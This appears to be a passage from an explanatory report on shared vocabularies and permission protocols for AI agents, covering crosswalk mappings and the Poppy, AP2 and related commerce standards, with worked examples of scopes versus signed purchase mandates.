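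Contributors must base each mapping on a published specification or a working service. If their system has no counterpart for a shared term, they must enter `no_mapping` and explain why. *Proposal* warns that forced mappings would hide the differences the vocabulary is supposed to reveal. Like SNOMED International's status codes for unmapped concepts, a `no_mapping` entry gives a receiver that fails closed a clear reason to refuse.

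The first draft lists 34 terms, mostly for the mechanics of authorization. They include `issuer_did` for the issuer's identifier, `check_revocation` for checking whether someone has withdrawn a credential, and `spend_limit` for a budget ceiling. The draft defines `scope` as "permitted action classes" but lists none. The definition of `spend_limit` does not specify whether the ceiling applies to each purchase or to the total, or whether it includes tax.

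Madhira's software can only allow or deny a request, while the draft has five possible decisions, so `no_mapping` is useful when translating between them. The draft's `permit` and `deny` match well, but `step_up`, which means the action needs stronger proof of identity, has no equivalent. Translating it as "deny" would be safe, but the agent would not learn that it could try again with better proof, and "allow" would skip the identity check.

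In May 2026, the project added a crosswalk for AgentGraph, a service that scans software for security problems. *feat(crosswalk): add AgentGraph crosswalk file (#82)* (kenneives, 2026) matches one shared term exactly and marks at least nine others `no_mapping`, including `passport_grade`. AgentGraph's grades, from A to F, rate a piece of software, while `passport_grade` rates an agent. A system that matched terms by the word "grade" could easily have paired them.

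The project's validation software found no errors in the file, but the maintainer found one by comparing the file with AgentGraph's live service. The file listed a field called `score`, while the service returns two numbers, `trust_score` and `security_score`. The maintainer accepted the file anyway, and kenneives promised to correct it in a later revision.

This real crosswalk has a milder version of the gross and net problem. Suppose a hospital accepts only software with a score of at least 80, and a program has a trust score of 90 and a security score of 60. The hospital's decision would depend on which number its developer took `score` to mean. The automatic check could not detect the ambiguity, but a comparison with real output did. This supports testing translations on sample cases.

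AI tools make such files easy to produce. kenneives credits Anthropic's Claude Code with help on the AgentGraph file, and Pidlisnyi describes working closely with AI. More crosswalks will help only if someone keeps checking them against working systems. Pidlisnyi considers six honest `no_mapping` entries usually better than six invented matches.

As of late August 2026, the public repository had 8 stars, which users give to projects they like, and 31 forks, copies that developers usually make to propose changes. These numbers suggest a modest group of contributors, but they do not show whether any organization relies on the vocabulary to decide what an agent may do.

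Pidlisnyi's main project is a separate protocol for agents' identity and authority. The September draft, *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), lists "semantic drift" among its open design questions and reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no working group chartered for agent identity or authorization. Madhira would divide the work among the IETF, the OpenID Foundation, W3C and industry groups, each responsible for a different layer.

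Several groups may produce competing hubs. In a July 2026 message to a W3C mailing list, Di Maio complained that new community groups were covering similar ground, sometimes with overlapping terms and conflicting meanings, and urged them to align their vocabularies. If 200 organizations divided evenly among four hubs, they would still need 400 mappings to and from their hubs, plus 12 one-way mappings between the hubs. Those 12 would add little work, but a request between organizations on different hubs would need three translations, and an error in one mapping between hubs could affect every request from one group of 50 organizations to another.

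## Shopping and payment protocols: permissions for one kind of transaction

In online shopping, several groups of large companies are already writing competing sets of agent permissions. Agreement should be easier here than in medicine, because a wrong order usually costs money rather than harming someone's health, and shops, banks and card networks already exchange prices in a common form. The designs differ mainly in how much one permission covers. Some give an agent broad access to a customer's account, while others authorize a single purchase.

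### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, on October 6, 2026. According to the protocol's website, a company currently either blocks a customer's agent or lets it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer can. Poppy adds levels of access between these two. In the website's hotel example, any agent may search for rooms, but an agent may see reservations only after the customer has signed in and may book a room only with the customer's approval.

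To take part, a company publishes a file called `poppy.json` at a fixed address on its website. The file identifies the company, lists the scopes an agent may request, and gives instructions for reaching the company's software or its customer service agent. The customer signs in on the company's own page through OAuth and chooses which access to grant. That access lasts until the customer or the company revokes it.

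Draft 0.1, published on October 9, had two common scopes, `poppy:read` and `poppy:write`. A customer could let the agent view the account, make changes, or both. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, calls these two scopes "the whole menu for now". Companies would have shared the names, but each would have decided which changes `poppy:write` allowed, so it might have covered returning a jacket at one company and moving money at another.

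Version 1.0, released on November 13, appears to leave more of the naming to companies. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the specification's example file for an invented company. It contains four scopes:

| Scope | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `orders:read` | Seeing orders, returns and bookings |
| `orders:write` | Exchanging or returning items, and changing bookings |
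| `addresses` | Seeing and changing saved shipping addresses |
| `poppy:browser-sign-in` | Using the website while signed in, with the other access the customer approves |

Only the last scope has the protocol's prefix. The others look like the company's own terms, so another shop could let `orders:write` cover placing new orders as well.

The file also gives hints about its scopes in fields that other companies can use. One field indicates whether a scope exposes personal data, and another describes the changes it permits. The example marks `orders:read` as making no changes and `orders:write` as "irreversible". An agent can therefore be more careful with an irreversible scope even at a company whose terms it has never seen. A pharmacy could usefully mark "renew" in the same way, but an agent still could not tell from the hint whether "renew" includes rosuvastatin.

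But a hint covers a whole scope, and `orders:write` combines several acts. A customer who wants the agent to return a jacket must also let it change bookings. SMART's scopes at least separate creating a record from changing or deleting one. Many customers may not examine scopes this closely. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most people to accept the recommended defaults, so whoever sets the defaults will largely decide what agents may do.

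### What a signed mandate fixes

A broad scope does not show whether the customer wanted a particular jacket. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply evidence that the customer authorized the agent to make a specific purchase. The evidence is a signed record of what the customer authorized, called a mandate.

In AP2's first version, a purchase with the customer present works roughly like this:

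1. The shop prepares a cart that lists the items, the total price, the shop's name and an expiry time, and signs it.
2. The customer reviews the cart and signs an authorization tied to that cart and to the payment, using a key on a device she controls.
3. The receiver checks both signatures and confirms that the customer's signature belongs to this cart and this payment.
4. It refuses the purchase if the cart has expired or if the amount differs from what the customer signed.

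The customer's signature covers a short code calculated from the cart's contents. If the agent or anyone else changes the jacket or the price afterward, the code no longer matches the cart.

A customer who will be asleep when the agent buys something can sign an intent mandate in advance. The mandate has an expiry time and can limit the shops and products, or require that the item be refundable. It also describes the purchase in ordinary language, such as "a warm waterproof jacket". Software cannot check this description as exactly as it can check a price.

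Banking has a similar design, with permissions narrower than a broad scope but wider than a single cart. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards group, describes a signed token that lets an agent approve payments up to a set amount from a named account. In its example, a $125,000 payment exceeds the bank's threshold for automatic approval, so the software sends it to a person.

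Much of this work is unfinished. AP2 is an extension to A2A and MCP, with capabilities planned in phases from version 0.1. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on standards for agent transactions. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that these transactions need human authorization and agent limits that others can verify cryptographically. In August, FIDO and a European project called WE BUILD pointed to the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation (McConvey, *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, 2026). A month later, FIDO, Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, were still developing their frameworks (McConvey, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity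 standards evolve*, 2026).

EMVCo has published its own framework for card payments by agents, but only as a draft for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), shops, card networks and the banks that issue cards do not routinely tell each other what a customer authorized an agent to do, and the framework addresses this gap.

### One jacket under both designs

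Suppose a customer wants her agent to buy a warm jacket from Manzanita Supply, an invented shop on Poppy's website. The jacket costs $180 and delivery costs $12.

With Poppy, the agent reads Manzanita's file and looks through the jackets without signing in. The customer then signs in on Manzanita's page and lets the agent make changes, which at this shop includes placing orders. With AP2, Manzanita signs a cart for one jacket at $192, and the customer approves that cart. The two permissions differ as follows:

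| Question | "Make changes" | Signed cart |
|---|---|---|
| Which jacket may the agent buy? | Any that the shop lets it order | The one in the cart |
| How much may it spend? | No limit in the permission itself | $192 |
| Where may it shop? | Manzanita | Manzanita |
| How long does the permission last? | Until someone revokes it | Until the cart expires |
| May it cancel an older order? | Yes, if the shop counts that as a change | No |

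If the agent chooses a $240 jacket by mistake, it has not exceeded its permission to make changes. Manzanita could still ask the customer to approve the order, as the hotel does in Poppy's example. But according to PyTorchKR, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval are planned features that Poppy has not yet added. Until it does, the customer's bank would presumably have to rely on Manzanita's own record that she approved the order.

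A mandate doesn't replace the account permission either. The agent may need to sign in to use the customer's loyalty discount, and the signed cart doesn't stop it from using that access to change her saved address. A careful design would combine a narrow account scope with a mandate for each purchase.

The mandate helps less when the customer is absent. Suppose she authorizes a warm jacket for up to $200, and the agent finds one for $190 with $15 delivery. The agent may buy it if the limit applies to the jacket alone, but not if it applies to the $205 total. Misreading the limit is the same kind of mistake as confusing gross and net repair costs. The shop can fix this by defining the total precisely, but that will not settle whether the jacket is warm enough.

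### Why payments are easier, and where the advantage runs out

A payment has an amount in a specific currency, and its parties have account numbers. Software can check whether $192 is within a $200 limit without interpreting anything. It can't as easily determine whether a prescription renewal requires a new medical assessment. A few card networks connect a large share of shops and banks, so a format they adopted could spread quickly. Mistaken payments are also easier to reverse than mistaken prescriptions.

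The existence of liability rules is a weaker reason than it first appears. Card networks have long had procedures for disputed charges, but AP2's overview notes that current systems for authentication, authorization and liability assume that a person takes part directly. If the agent buys a thin jacket, the customer authorized the agent but didn't choose that jacket, and a dispute procedure built around stolen cards doesn't obviously settle who should pay. Neely makes the same criticism of Poppy, saying it can establish who is allowed in but not who is responsible for an agent's mistake.

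The Emerging Payments Association Asia has begun a 12-month program on agent payments in Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, Australia and Korea. *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that these markets are increasingly fragmented over liability and trust. Liability rules for payments are older than those for agent permissions, but they still need work before they cover agents.

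Returns are the first case where a fixed amount is not enough. In one of Poppy's examples, a customer finds that a Manzanita jacket isn't warm enough and asks whether the agent can return it. The agent offers to ask the shop about a return and about something warmer. If the customer paid $192, one shop might refund all of it, another might keep the $12 for delivery, and a third might offer only store credit. An agent with `orders:write` could accept any of these. If it exchanges the jacket for one that costs $60 more, it is also making a new purchase. The original mandate does not cover this, so the shop would need a new mandate.

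Subscriptions cause a different problem, because the customer sees one price but agrees to many payments. Suppose an agent may spend $20 on coffee, and a shop charges $18 for one bag or $15 a bag with a monthly subscription. Both prices are within the limit, and the subscription is cheaper per bag, but it costs $180 over a year. A mandate has to either state the payment frequency, end date and cancellation terms or forbid recurring payments. The running totals in Madhira's proposal would help only if the limit covered later months.

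Substitutions raise almost the same problem as in the pharmacy. Suppose an agent orders oat milk, the store has none, and an employee packs almond milk at the same price. The total and both parties are correct, and the bank probably won't notice anything wrong because it usually receives the amount and not the shopping list. For a customer with a nut allergy, the error is dangerous. A signed cart identifies the product, so the store has no authority to change it without asking, but an intent mandate for "plant milk" would allow the almond milk.

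Payment standards can therefore specify the payment more easily than the goods. An agreement on amount, currency, payee and expiry could work in many sectors, including for the purchase of a patient's atorvastatin, but shops and pharmacies would still have to define which replacements they may supply.

### Adoption and rival standards

Poppy has spread quickly for a new standard. Sierra names Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the original partners, and announced 35 more design partners three days later. According to poppy.md, these included OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard. Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on the partner lists as of October 11. Sixty more companies had joined by the release of version 1.0. Sierra says the protocol is now enabled for every user of Muse, Meta's personal agent, and every merchant on Shopify.

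Those figures measure availability more than use. Shopify publishes the file automatically, so a merchant may have one without knowing it. At Mercury, a financial technology company, agents can check balances and request transfers. Mercury sends a transfer only after it passes the account's approval policy. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, and asks the customer to approve an upgrade before payment. The consumer lender Synchrony also appears among the live examples, but PyTorchKR notes that the announcement describes the company as exploring the idea.

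The speed of these changes has also caused problems. *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) counts four drafts in a month. On November 17, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores and Mercury and found that all four used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An agent that supported only the new version could not have read them. Refusing to proceed is the safe result, and the files should be easy to update, but the mismatch in format would have stopped the agent before any question of meaning arose.

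Several other protocols cover parts of the same ground:

| Protocol | Main developers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | The whole shopping process |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout through an AI agent |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa and Cloudflare | Proving an agent's identity on each request |
| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT) | Decagon and Instinct | Agent identity and the customer's authority |

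Of these protocols, UCP is the closest to a core vocabulary with industry profiles. Slides by Handa (2026) show common components for payment, loyalty, location and linking a customer's accounts, with separate extensions for shopping, food orders and hotel bookings. Shops and agents declare which features they support, and Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* lists subscriptions and delivery terms among these features. This helps an agent discover that a shop sells subscriptions, but the agent still needs to know whether its customer wants one.

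ACP's role has already changed. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes it as a standard for completing a purchase inside ChatGPT. AI Central's *The New Middlemen* reports that customers now finish their purchases on the shop's own site, with ACP connecting the agent to the shop's checkout. A permission written for purchases inside ChatGPT may name a step that the agent no longer performs.

Several companies support more than one of the rival protocols. When Poppy launched, Stripe and Shopify already belonged to a rival protocol run by Visa (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). Visa joined Poppy's design partners three days later. Instinct helped to launch Poppy while also developing PACT. Google and Amazon, both missing from Poppy's October lists, appear among UCP's supporters alongside Meta. Shopify also helped write a commerce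 extension that connects Poppy to UCP, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接*).

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for one. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their agent payment protocols interoperable (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Amounts and payees should carry over well from one protocol to another. A ban on subscriptions or substitutions will carry over only if each protocol has a field for it and the receiver is required to refuse any condition it doesn't recognize.
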